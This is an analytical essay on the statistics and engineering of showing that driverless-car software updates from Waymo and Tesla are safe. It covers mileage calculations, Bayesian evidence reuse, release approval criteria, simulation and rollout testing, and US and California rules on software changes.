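The most direct way for Waymo to show California that its freeway corrections work is to drive cars running the corrected software and count the failures. A short calculation gives the number of miles needed, and it also applies to Tesla's robotaxis and the release Tesla's customers receive afterward.

### A record without collisions

Suppose a release has major collisions at a constant rate of λ per mile, and each happens independently of the others. The number of collisions in n miles then follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of exactly k collisions as

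P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

For k = 0 this is e^(−λn). The higher the rate, the smaller the chance of a clean record, and it falls to 5% when

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n miles without a collision, a company can claim with 95% confidence that its software's collision rate is below about 3/n per mile. If the rate were higher, that many miles would include at least one collision more than 95% of the time. The probability that the software is that safe also depends on how safe it was likely to be before those miles were driven, so it is not necessarily 95%.

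Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, applied almost the same formula to deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling such cars.

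Fleets have grown since then, but at the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in autumn 2025, 275 million miles would still take more than two and a half years. Waymo replaces its software far more often than that.

The formula assumes that the event rate is constant, that events are independent, that the software doesn't change, and that the cars drive in the conditions to which the company will apply the result. Independence is doubtful when every car in a fleet runs the same release. For example, seven Waymo cars drove into Bay Area freeway roadworks on the same day. If events come in bursts of seven, a record with no events limits the rate of bursts to 3/n, but the rate of events only to 21/n.

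### Tesla's figures

The robotaxis need to drive about 1.98 million miles without a major collision to show that they at least match Tesla's figure for the average American driver. They need about 18 million to show that they at least match its figure for supervised driving.

| Miles per major collision | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence | Chance of two million clean miles at exactly this rate |
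|---|---|---|
| 660,164 (average American driver) | 1.98 million | 5% |
| 2,031,221 (Teslas driven by people, safety features on) | 6.1 million | 37% |
| 6,006,200 (FSD with a supervising driver) | 18 million | 72% |

MundoNow reported nearly two million unsupervised miles. If those miles were clean, they would just about support the first claim, but they would hardly distinguish between the other two rates, because a clean record is quite likely at either.

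Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports Tesla's statement that its vehicles caused no notable incidents in their first 380,000 unsupervised miles, up to July. That is less precise than a claim of no collisions, and the national figure includes collisions regardless of who caused them. Even with no major collisions, 380,000 miles would support only a claim of fewer than one per 127,000 miles.

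The zero-event test is also hard for good software to pass. A release that exactly matched the supervised figure would have only a 5% chance of completing 18 million miles without a major collision, and a release would have to be more than four times better than that to pass more often than not. Allowing one collision raises the requirement to about 28 million miles.

The benchmark for human drivers is uncertain, even though it is given to six digits. Tesla calculates it by dividing national mileage by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. It acknowledges that sampling and unreported crashes could skew the result either way. The benchmark also changes over time. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) put it at 698,781 miles in November 2025. A larger problem is that the comparison sets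 airbag crashes against tow-away crashes. If this still inflates the comparison threefold, as it did in the version researchers reviewed for Reuters, the fair benchmark is close to two million miles and the robotaxis need about six million.

### Miles from several releases

Tesla's two million miles span different releases and operating conditions. Teslarati reports that in early September the robotaxis were running early versions of v15 with about 40% of the planned improvements, and that Tesla was waiting to merge more of v15 before it started driving overnight. At the time, the service ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m.

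If release 1 drove n₁ miles at rate λ₁, release 2 drove n₂ miles at rate λ₂, and so on, the chance of a clean total is

e^(−(λ₁n₁ + λ₂n₂ + …))

A total with no collisions therefore limits only the average of the releases' collision rates, weighted by miles. Suppose earlier releases drove 1.8 million miles and the newest one drove 200,000, all without a collision. The combined 2 million miles support an average rate below one collision per 668,000 miles, but the newest release's own miles support only a rate below one per 67,000. If its true rate were one per 200,000 miles, more than three times the average American driver's, it would still have a 37% chance of having no collisions so far.

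A company needs some evidence that a particular update is no worse than the software it replaces, because an update can introduce a new fault, as Waymo's August 2025 release did. If each release were certain to improve on the last, the company wouldn't need that evidence, since the average across releases would if anything be too pessimistic about the newest.

### The chance that a small rollout reveals a fault

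A staged rollout can provide some of this evidence. If a new fault shows itself on average once in N miles, the chance that it does so at least once in m miles is

1 − e^(−m/N)

A fault that occurs on average once in 500,000 miles has an 18% chance of appearing during a 100,000-mile rollout. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1.5 million miles, three times the average distance between occurrences. If the release runs on 1% of a fleet that drives two million miles a week, that would take 75 weeks.

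Private cars collect miles much faster. Tesla's customers were driving more than 20 million miles a day with FSD in early 2026, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). One per cent of that fleet would cover 1.5 million miles in about a week. If Tesla instead sent the release to everyone at once, the same fault would occur about 40 times on the first day. Drivers would presumably catch most of those errors, but the comparison is a strong reason to pause between stages.

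The formula gives the chance that the fault occurs, which is higher than the chance that anyone notices it. If engineers notice only half of its occurrences, they need twice the miles for the same chance of catching it. More miles also don't help if the fault can't occur where and when the first cars drive. For example, a fault involving school buses will not appear during the summer holidays.

A release can also contain several rare faults. Ten independent faults, each occurring once in five million miles, together cause one event per 500,000 miles. A rollout of 100,000 miles again has an 18% chance of revealing at least one of them, but only a 2% chance of revealing any particular one. If the company finds and repairs one, the other nine remain.

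### The cost of comparing two releases

Some regressions make a familiar failure more frequent, so a single event can't show that the new release is worse. Suppose a company knows that its old release has one such event per million miles and wants to detect a doubling of that rate. In ten million miles, it would expect ten events at the old rate and twenty at the doubled rate. Both counts vary by chance, so the company needs a threshold. If it flags the new release at 16 or more events, the Poisson distribution gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 84% chance of detecting the doubling.

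With one million miles, the comparison is almost useless, because an alarm set to trigger at four or more events would detect a doubled rate only 14% of the time. Ten million miles are enough only if the company knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from the old release's record, it needs roughly 20 million miles with each release.

Testing for rarer events takes proportionally more driving. At Tesla's supervised rate of one major collision per six million miles, the same test needs about 60 million miles. The robotaxis have driven about two million miles, while customers drive 60 million in three days. Tesla can therefore make the comparison for major collisions only after many customers have the release, and the results will reflect the supervising drivers as well as the software.

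Small changes are even harder to detect. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence. For reported crashes, which are far more common, the figure is 65 million miles. Both figures are optimistic because the calculation treats the human rate as exactly known.

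### How much old evidence carries over

A company that discards all its earlier miles after each update starts from zero every few weeks, while one that keeps them all assumes that the update made nothing worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise current practice for this "all-or-nothing" choice. Engineers have long used the records of older machines to assess new ones, but this is harder with software, according to Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*.

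Researchers associated with City, University of London, have developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Hardly anyone could justify a complete prior distribution for a driverless car. With the conservative method, an assessor makes only a few statements they can defend, then calculates the least favourable answer across every prior distribution that fits those statements.

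*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to RAND's question about deaths. It assumes an assessor who is 90% confident, before any road test, that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor also accepts that no car's failure rate can fall below a tiny minimum, because hardware can break. Under these assumptions, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, compared with RAND's 275 million. With only 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million. The method therefore requires fewer miles when there is good evidence from outside the road test, such as separate verification of a simple emergency-stop system, and more when there is not.

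For an update from version A to version B, the assessor adds one statement, a confidence φ that B is no worse than A. Let θ be the prior confidence that A meets its safety goal, p the failure rate that B must not exceed, and n_A and n_B the clean miles of the two versions. Leaving out some very small terms, the least favourable confidence in B is

C ≈ G / (G + (1 − θ)e^(−p(n_A + n_B)) + (1 − φ)e^(−p·n_B)), where G = θ + φ − 1

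G is the weight on the case in which both versions are good. The next term covers the case in which both narrowly miss the requirement, which becomes less likely with clean miles from either version. The last term covers a regression, in which A was nearly perfect and B is not. It doesn't include n_A because more miles on the old version provide no evidence about a fault introduced in the new one.

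After 69 million clean miles with version A, the number of miles B needs depends heavily on φ, the assessor's confidence that B is no worse than A. If the assessor is certain, B needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than A needed. The formula also implies that at 95% B needs a little over 70 million, so A's record saves no miles compared with assessing B from scratch, provided the assessor has 90% confidence that B meets its own safety goal.

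A company that wants to reuse its miles must therefore be very sure that its update is no worse before the update has driven enough to show it. If one release in 20 had made driving more dangerous overall, it would be fair to start with 95% confidence in the update, which is too low for the old miles to be of any use. One new fault doesn't show that an update is more dangerous overall, since the same update may have repaired several others. Waymo's August release could have lowered the total crash rate even though it drove past school buses, but the company would need a way to establish that without waiting for crashes.

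Tesla's benchmark for average drivers uses events about 139 times as frequent as deaths, which divides all these mileages by 139. The old release would need about 500,000 clean miles, and the new one about 140,000 at 99% confidence or 1.2 million at 80%, all of which are feasible for a pilot. The first premise, 90% confidence that the software alone is 100 times safer than the average driver, is hard to justify when Tesla itself claims a factor of nine with a person supervising.

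A change of conditions weakens old evidence even if the software stays the same. In Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in one city. Difficult scenes fall from 14% to 9%, which gives the assessor 90% confidence that summer is no worse. But 1,000 winter scenes without a failure count only as much as about 120 in summer, and further winter driving adds less and less. An expanding pilot usually moves to faster roads and worse weather, where it is harder to argue that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. The paper leaves the case where software and conditions change together to future work, although a new release for a wider area changes both.

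Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, ask how much further a fleet can drive before the risk of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. If there is a 90% prior chance that the software has no dangerous fault, then after T miles without an accident, the chance of completing another 5T miles safely is at least 94%. The worst case is a fault that occurs about once in 2.7T miles, which is rare enough to have caused no accident in the first T miles but frequent enough that one is likely in the next 5T.

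This "confidence horizon" suits a pilot that grows slowly. In a fleet of constant size, one safe year supports about five more. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, one safe year supports only about another year and a half, because the growing fleet uses up the miles faster. Two million safe miles would support ten million more, which Tesla's supervised fleet drives in half a day. Bishop and colleagues do not expect substantial confidence that cars sold to millions of people are free of dangerous faults. For those cars, they offer the simple version only as an approximation for early tests.

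The talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) objects to the whole approach. It argues that extending a test because earlier miles were free of accidents exposes other road users to undue risk, even when the developer claims the system is probably perfect, and that phased releases of updates have the same problem. It proposes extending driving as the wider safety argument becomes stronger. The two positions are closer than they look, because the conservative calculations rely heavily on prior confidence, which only good engineering evidence can justify.

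### Faster evidence

Kalra and Paddock say pilots may be essential before widespread use, and they recommend other methods alongside road miles. Less severe events can provide evidence sooner. By RAND's figures, that evidence requires only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) argued that crashes were the better measure because seat belts and airbags will still keep most of them from becoming fatal. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the cars encounter the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

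Minor crashes can give an early answer. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles of Tesla's Austin service. It also cited Tesla's figure for human drivers of one minor collision per 229,000 miles, a rate that would produce about 3.5 crashes over the same distance. At that rate, the Poisson probability of 14 or more crashes is about one in 50,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation. However, the two figures may not cover the same kinds of crash, and more miles would not correct that.

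A company that estimates serious crashes from minor ones must multiply by the share of crashes that are serious and assume that the new release leaves this share unchanged. But software that brakes too readily may often be bumped lightly from behind and have few serious crashes, while software that almost never scrapes another car may still drive into floodwater. The only direct way to measure the share for a new release is to count its serious crashes, which are too rare to count reliably in a pilot's miles.

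Near misses are more frequent still, but their relation to accidents is even less certain. On Tesla's Article 39 dashboard, Teslas using supervised FSD had 74% to 84% fewer automatic emergency-braking events than manually driven Teslas with active safety features on, but only 40% to 69% fewer major collisions. A prediction based on emergency braking alone would have overstated the reduction in collisions.

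The records must also distinguish between kinds of failure. A monitor that decides when a car should brake can brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should, and the second error is usually much more dangerous. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that if the data record only that the monitor failed, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Detailed logs help, but once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't. Engineers have to reconstruct that with a model, so counts of near misses depend partly on simulation too.

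Simulation can produce millions of dangerous scenes without endangering anyone. Suppose a simulated car crashes in ten of 10,000 scenes in which another vehicle cuts in. If such cut-ins happen once in 1,000 miles, this implies one cut-in crash per million miles. The estimate assumes that the simulated scenes are as difficult as real ones, that the simulated sensors and drivers behave realistically, and that the company knows how often cut-ins occur. If cut-ins are five times as common as the company thinks, the rate of these crashes is also five times as high. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically need validated simulation models, detailed data or a complete prior distribution.

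## How a new release is tested before it reaches every car

A pilot accumulates miles too slowly to judge each release, so most of the evidence has to come from tests that a company runs before the software reaches passengers. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by nine Waymo employees, describes how the company weighs this evidence and lists twelve criteria for approving a release. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), a summary for general readers, the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. Industry and regulators usually define safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows some risk to remain if the company judges it acceptably low.

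### Waymo's twelve criteria

| Criterion | Evidence that reviewers need |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, with the chance and worst plausible harm of each, and fixes for those above the risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | A passed test for each written requirement, or a risk assessment where there is none |
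| Collision avoidance | Results in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Real and simulated collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Road rules | Minimum scores on test scenes, and rates of violations on the road or in simulation |
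| Vulnerable road users | A review of notable events with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity situations | Coverage of scenes that could cause serious injury, how often new ones turn up, and results in them |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible outcome of each reported bug, and a decision on what to do about it |
| Risk management | Review and timely closure of every risk that remains above "very low" |
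| Field safety | Continuous monitoring of cars in service, with the option of suspending service |

Some of these criteria concern how the car drives, while others, such as system safety and risk management, concern whether engineers have finished their planned analyses and repairs. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine risks from so many sources into a single number, so senior staff weigh the twelve results together. One failing indicator seldom decides whether a release goes ahead, although single events have blocked some deployments and restricted others.

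Weighing the results together makes sense when improving one makes another worse. A car that brakes earlier for pedestrians may also stop more often for no reason, which a review of collisions alone would miss. But weighing results together also makes it easier to explain away a bad one, especially close to a launch date. Waymo guards against this mainly by setting the targets before each evaluation.

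Reviewers assess a new release by combining its test results with road data from earlier releases that they consider still relevant to its behaviour. The conservative Bayesian calculations required an assessor to state, as a number, their confidence that the new version was no worse, but Waymo's paper contains no such number.

### Who approves a release and what outsiders can check

An expert owns each criterion, runs its tests, and writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then makes the decision and is accountable for it.

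The Board also decides how Waymo will introduce the release. It can exclude a new condition, such as denser fog, from the operational design domain. It can have the release installed in stages and limit the miles the fleet may drive, both in total and in each city. A mileage limit reduces expected harm, which is the rate of harm multiplied by the distance driven. If reviewers fear that a release could cause a serious collision as often as once in 500,000 miles, a limit of 50,000 miles keeps the expected number of serious collisions at 0.1 or less. Limits for each city are useful because rainfall within the approved range may be rare in one city and common in another.

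Outsiders can read the criteria and some of the methods, which Waymo has described in other papers, but they cannot see a candidate release's scores. Favarò and colleagues also omit the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. A separate team writes Waymo's safety case. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, defines a safety case as a formal explanation of how a company determines that its cars are safe enough to drive without a human. That team and its reviewers also work at Waymo.

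Outsiders can check outcomes through crash reports, recalls and traffic citations. Waymo says its data from after deployment validate its predictions. Researchers can compare the crash data with human drivers' records, but not with Waymo's unpublished predictions. If Waymo published a predicted collision rate before each release, anyone could later check how well the approval process predicts collisions.

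The release that caused the school bus fault came out about three months after the paper. Under the criterion on road rules, Waymo is supposed to measure the success rate per encounter for each behaviour it prioritises. Waymo hasn't said whether stopping for school buses was one of those behaviours, or how the August candidate scored.

### Replaying recorded drives

In one of the cheapest tests, engineers feed the same recorded sensor data to the new software and the old release, then compare the outputs. Because the input is identical, they can quickly find any pedestrian the old release detected but the new one missed. They can repeat this on thousands of hours of recorded driving without putting a car on the road.

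Replay is a much weaker test of what the car does next. *Physical AI* points out that different actions would have produced different observations, so a recording cannot show the outcome of a changed policy. Suppose that in the recording the robotaxi edges forward, and another driver lets it merge as a result. If the new release would have waited, the recording cannot show whether that driver would have gone first or both cars would have hesitated. The camera images were also recorded along the old release's path, so they become less relevant with each second after the new release's plan diverges from it.

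A good score on recordings can therefore mislead. *Physical AI* cites a robot-learning study in which researchers saved several versions of a network during training. The version with the lowest error on held-out recordings performed significantly worse in action than the version with the highest success rate.

### Closed-loop simulation and its accuracy

In closed-loop simulation, the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, which it can't do in replay. Engineers can also repeat a dangerous scene with small changes in speed, distance or timing. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the method behind one of the twelve criteria. The method tests whether the car can avoid or soften a collision when another road user does something surprising. Software that started conflicts, for example by cutting in, could still do well on this test. The criterion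 for high-severity situations covers both conflicts that the car starts and those it responds to.

Cavaleri and colleagues describe collisions in which two automated cars react to each other. Tests with one automated car among scripted vehicles miss these collisions, which are relevant to a staged rollout, when cars with the old and new releases share the same streets. A company that simulates the new release only with copies of itself would not test how the two versions react to each other.

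The newest simulators use a neural network called a world model, which learns from recordings to predict what the sensors will show after each action, so engineers don't have to build every object and physical effect by hand. But *Physical AI* warns that a model trained on demonstrations, which contain few failures, tends to predict that actions succeed. A driving fleet records very few crashes, so a world model trained on its data might show a car passing through a narrow gap where a real car would hit something. Robotics researchers can reduce this bias by letting robots experiment freely and recording the slips and collisions, which no company could do on public roads.

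A simulator that engineers adjusted to match the old release may be accurate for everything that release did but wrong about situations it never encountered. If the new release drives closer to parked cars, for example, it enters situations for which the simulator has little data. The recordings used to adjust the simulator can't reveal this error, so engineers have to set aside some real drives to check the simulator against.

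The best recent measurements of how well simulation predicts reality come from robot arms. *Physical AI* reports that results in SIMPLER, a simulator built to match real robots' cameras, surroundings and controls, tracked real success far better than errors on recordings did. In WorldGym, which uses a learned video model, simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.78 with real ones, so they accounted for about 61% of the variation in the real rates.

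A simulator with such a correlation is useful for discarding bad candidates, but its predicted rates may still be wrong. A simulator that overstated every success rate by ten percentage points would have a perfect correlation. Two consecutive driving releases may also differ less than the robot policies did, which would make them harder to rank.

Engineers can correct a simulator's average error by running some scenes in both the simulator and a real car. Suppose a release passes 98% of 10,000 simulated scenes. In 100 scenes run both ways, it passes 97 in simulation and 94 in the car. Subtracting the three-point difference from 98% gives an estimate of 95%. A method called SureSim applies this idea to robots and calculates a margin of error. It needed 20% to 25% fewer physical trials than real testing alone to reach a similar margin. The correction holds only for the software and conditions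 in which engineers measured it, so they need to measure it again for each new release.

Driving companies have published little comparable evidence. Favarò and colleagues give no figure for how closely Waymo's simulated results have matched later results on the road. Evidence from robot arms may also make simulation look more reliable than it is for driving, because simulating a drawer does not involve predicting how a cyclist will behave.

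### Negative flips

Engineers can run the old and new releases on the same test scenes and compare the results one by one. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate (NFR) for this purpose. It is the share of test cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. For N driving scenes,

NFR = (1/N) Σ 1(the old release passes scene i and the new one fails it)

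The term after the Σ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the old release passes 9,700 of 10,000 scenes and the new one passes 9,800, but the new release fails 50 scenes that the old one passed:

| | New release passes | New release fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old release passes | 9,650 | 50 |
| Old release fails | 150 | 150 |

The pass rate rises from 97% to 98%, and the negative flip rate is 50 / 10,000 = 0.5%. A quarter of the new release's 200 failures are on tests that the old release passed. The pass rates alone don't show this, because they would be the same with any number of negative flips from zero to 200.

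The average also treats all scenes as equally common. Suppose each of the 150 repaired scenes occurs once in 100 million miles, and each of the 50 newly failed ones once in ten million. The repairs then prevent 1.5 failures per million miles, while the new failures add five, so the new release has the better test score but fails more often on the road. It also matters whether the new failures have something in common. Unrelated failures may be borderline cases, but if all 50 happen at stopped school buses, the release has a fault that every car in the fleet will repeat.

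Some flips may be due to chance. Simulated traffic often includes random choices, so the same release can pass a borderline scene once and fail it the next time. If 200 of the 10,000 scenes have an even chance of either result, two runs of identical software will produce about 200 × ½ × ½ = 50 negative flips, a rate of 0.5%. Engineers should run the old release twice and count the negative flips before they blame the new release for a similar rate.

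A model retrained on more data can still produce negative flips, which are errors on cases the old model got right. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) measures them in the situation most like a fleet's, where the new model has trained on more data than the old one. *ELODI* (2022) notes that the new model makes some of these errors with high confidence, so engineers who reviewed only the scenes in which it was unsure would miss them.

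The method in *ELODI* first trains several copies of a network on the same data from different random starting points. The copies make different mistakes, and combining their outputs removes many of them. Running all the copies would be slow, so a single network learns to reproduce their combined behaviour. The paper reports a significantly lower negative flip rate for the resulting model. Its results are for classification, where each case has one correct label. Driving may be harder because several actions can be acceptable and each affects what happens next. The penalty for departing from the old network, used against catastrophic forgetting, could also reduce negative flips.

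The flip rate misses some regressions as well. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates that leave a model correct on a case but easier to push into an error. In driving, the old release might stop two metres from a pedestrian and the new one 20 centimetres away. Both would pass a test that counts only collisions, so engineers should also compare the stopping distances.

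Waymo's published criteria do not mention negative flips by name, though the criterion on predicted collisions includes a comparison with earlier releases. For collision avoidance, reviewers grade groups of scenes in aggregate, so better results in some scenes could offset worse ones in the same group. Minimum scores for each group limit this but don't prevent it. Fifty scenes are few enough for engineers to watch every one, and a company could require them to explain any flip in which someone might have died.

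### Testing with real hardware and real traffic

Before a car drives with the new release, engineers can run it on the same type of computer the car uses, with simulated sensors and roads. *Physical AI* calls this hardware-in-the-loop testing and says it can reveal delays that ordinary simulation misses. If a larger network takes 0.05 seconds longer to respond, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers another 1.5 metres before it starts to brake.

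A test track adds real brakes, tyres, cameras and weather. Engineers can send a dummy into the car's path, measure where the car stops, and compare the result with a simulation of the same manoeuvre. But a track has few kinds of street and no real traffic, and physical runs are slow. A system that succeeds 20 times in a row could still have a failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence, according to a calculation in *Physical AI*.

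In shadow mode, the new software runs in a car on the road while the old release or a human drives. It receives live sensor data and plans a path, and the car records where that plan differs from what the driver did. Unlike replaying recordings at the office, this lets the company test on every mile the car drives, including those it would never upload, and see whether the software runs fast enough on the car's own computer.

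Shadow mode can't show the consequences of the new software's choices, because that software isn't driving. The actual driver keeps returning the car to a sensible position, so the new software's small errors can't compound. If the old release is driving and both versions make the same mistake, the comparison shows no difference. Most differences are harmless. Suppose the two versions disagree once in 100 miles and one disagreement in 1,000 is dangerous. A million miles then produce 10,000 disagreements, and someone has to find the ten dangerous ones. Favarò and colleagues do not mention shadow mode, so it is unclear whether Waymo uses it when approving releases.

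Next, the new release drives with trained staff in the driver's seat. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that Waymo's cars had by then driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, most of them with a trained operator. These drives show how real people react to the car, and the staff can prevent many collisions.

When a staff member takes over from the software, Waymo has to simulate the rest of the event, so its predicted collision rate depends partly on the simulator's accuracy. Staff also can't drive enough miles to encounter many rare events.

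### Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback

Waymo introduces each release in stages across the fleet and in each city, following a plan set in advance. It monitors the cars more closely at the start to check whether they perform as predicted. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already described this kind of monitoring.

*Physical AI* proposes more specific checks, using the example of a fleet of robots that open vials. After replay, simulation and hardware tests, a small group of robots runs the new release under supervision while others do comparable work with the old release. The operator sets the criteria for success before the trial and expands the rollout only after the new release has worked across the whole intended range of conditions.

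Keeping a group of cars on the old release is useful because road conditions change from week to week. Suppose hard braking rises by 20% in cars with the new release during a rainy week. If it also rises by 20% in cars with the old one, the rain is the likely cause. For a fair comparison, the company should choose the cars at random within each city rather than ask for volunteers, who may drive on different roads and at different times from everyone else.

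*Physical AI* also recommends reporting results separately for each hardware configuration, because a better fleet average can hide a regression on one type of machine. For Tesla, this would mean separate results for each car model and computer. A good result on a robotaxi would not be enough to approve the release for a private car with different cameras or brakes.

Monitoring can find faults that no test covered, but the company must first recognise that something went wrong. A car that misses a ramp closure sign detects no error to report. Police, passengers and footage from school bus cameras may reveal such faults before the company notices them.

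If the new release causes problems, the company can stop the rollout and return to the previous release. *Physical AI* says that rollback should restore the whole configuration that engineers tested together, including settings and calibration, and that each machine should pass a physical check before it returns to work. For a robotaxi, the configuration could include maps and remote assistance software. An old driving network may not work properly with a newer map.

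Rolling back a release also restores the faults it fixed. In the example with 10,000 scenes, rollback would remove 50 new failures and bring back 150 old ones. A company may therefore prefer a hotfix, as Waymo did for the school buses, but a hotfix is a new release that engineers have had little time to test.

### Tesla's customers as testers

Tesla has made little public about its internal tests. It publishes release notes and overall crash rates but no list of approval criteria comparable to Waymo's. The last stage of testing is visible because customers take part in it. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 gets release date from Elon Musk* (2026), owners in the Early Access Program are the first customers to receive a new FSD release. Tesla's robotaxis had v15 before those owners did.

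Customers' complaints can quickly reach the top of Tesla. One owner wrote on X that v14 kept refusing to use the carpool lane and often changed lanes at the last second, and Musk replied that v15 should fix this. Teslarati, a trade publication, also says that FSD has "routine bugs from update to update". This is an impression, not a measurement, but it suggests that customers regularly find faults that Tesla's tests missed or that Tesla chose to accept.

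There is a good argument for first testing a release with customers who supervise the car, because they drive on far more kinds of road than paid staff could cover and are ready to intervene. Suppose a new fault causes a dangerous error once in 100,000 miles, and early-access owners together drive 200,000 miles a day. The error will occur about twice a day, so Tesla could discover it within days. If drivers fail to catch one error in 100, one will go uncorrected about every 50 days. If the whole fleet had the release and drove 20 million miles a day, about two errors would go uncorrected every day, so finding the fault in a small customer stage could prevent a great deal of harm.

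That result depends on how well customers supervise. If they miss one error in ten, an early-access owner will leave an error uncorrected every five days. Trained test drivers may do better, because supervising the software is their job and their employer can limit their hours and check their attention. Customers have other reasons to be in the car, and those who are used to an older release may trust the new one in places where it has become worse.

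Customers also share the risk with people who never agreed to it. A cyclist in the next lane can't decline an update as an owner can, and probably doesn't know which release the car is running. The same is true of Waymo's cars, and no company can test on public roads without exposing other people to some risk. A company can keep that risk small by testing thoroughly beforehand, starting with few cars and stopping when results are bad. *Physical AI* puts driving at traffic speed in the highest of its five risk tiers, for which it recommends independent review. Neither Waymo's approval process nor what Tesla has published provides for an outside reviewer.

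Testing with customers who supervise the software is a reasonable late stage if the company has set conditions for moving on to the next one, but it is doubtful that Tesla has. Musk set v15's wide release for December, apparently before any early-access owner had received the software. Tesla could still postpone the release if early results are poor, but it has not said how many interventions, or what kinds, would cause a delay.

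## What the law requires when driving software changes

A company that retrains its driving network on recordings from its pilot may need outside approval before installing the new release on every car, even if the release has passed the company's own tests. Whether it does depends on the country, whether a person supervises the software, and what the release lets the car do.

### United States: self-certification and recalls

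No American authority approves a car model before it goes on sale. California's regulations (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.00*) summarize the federal rule that nobody may sell a vehicle for public roads unless its manufacturer certifies that it meets the federal safety standards or has an exemption from them. Those standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, but not whether software stops for a school bus. A retrained network therefore needs no federal approval, as long as the car still meets the standards.

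Federal control comes mainly after release. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety-related defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, notify the owners and repair the fault for free. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. The same rules apply to software and hardware defects, and a manufacturer that has already sent out corrected software must still report the defect.

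A software recall often describes a repair that the company has already finished. Engineers can write and install a correction within weeks, while the five-day reporting period starts only when the company decides that the fault is a safety defect. Every car in Waymo's school bus recall had the hotfix before the company decided on the recall. The report still puts the cause, the dates and the number of cars on public record and gives NHTSA a remedy to check. The weak point is the start of the five-day period, because before NHTSA can penalise a company for deciding too late, it must establish when the company knew enough to decide.

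NHTSA also collects crash reports under a standing order. The June 2025 version gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes involving automated or supervised driving. The order does not require a report when a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, so NHTSA may learn of the fault only from the company, the police or a school district.

The federal steps taken in 2026 don't change what the law requires next week. On 31 July, NHTSA asked for comments on new guidance for automated driving systems, which may include chapters on roadworks, safety cases and monitoring after deployment, according to summaries by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until July 2027. In June, countries also voted for a global technical regulation on automated driving systems, which the United States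 had helped to write. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, explains that such a regulation takes effect through each country's own rule-making. It does not bind American manufacturers until NHTSA turns it into a federal rule.

### California: permits for where and when a car drives

California adds a permit for driverless cars that carry the public. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the version of the rules adopted in 2026, lists seven changes that need the department's approval first:

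- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in snow
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

A new software version is not on the list of changes that require an amended permit. A company could change every parameter in its network without one if the cars kept to the same roads, hours and conditions, but would need one to run the old network for an extra hour each night. The list protects well against distribution shift when cars move to new surroundings. It does little to prevent a regression on streets the cars already use, which is how Waymo's August 2025 release went wrong.

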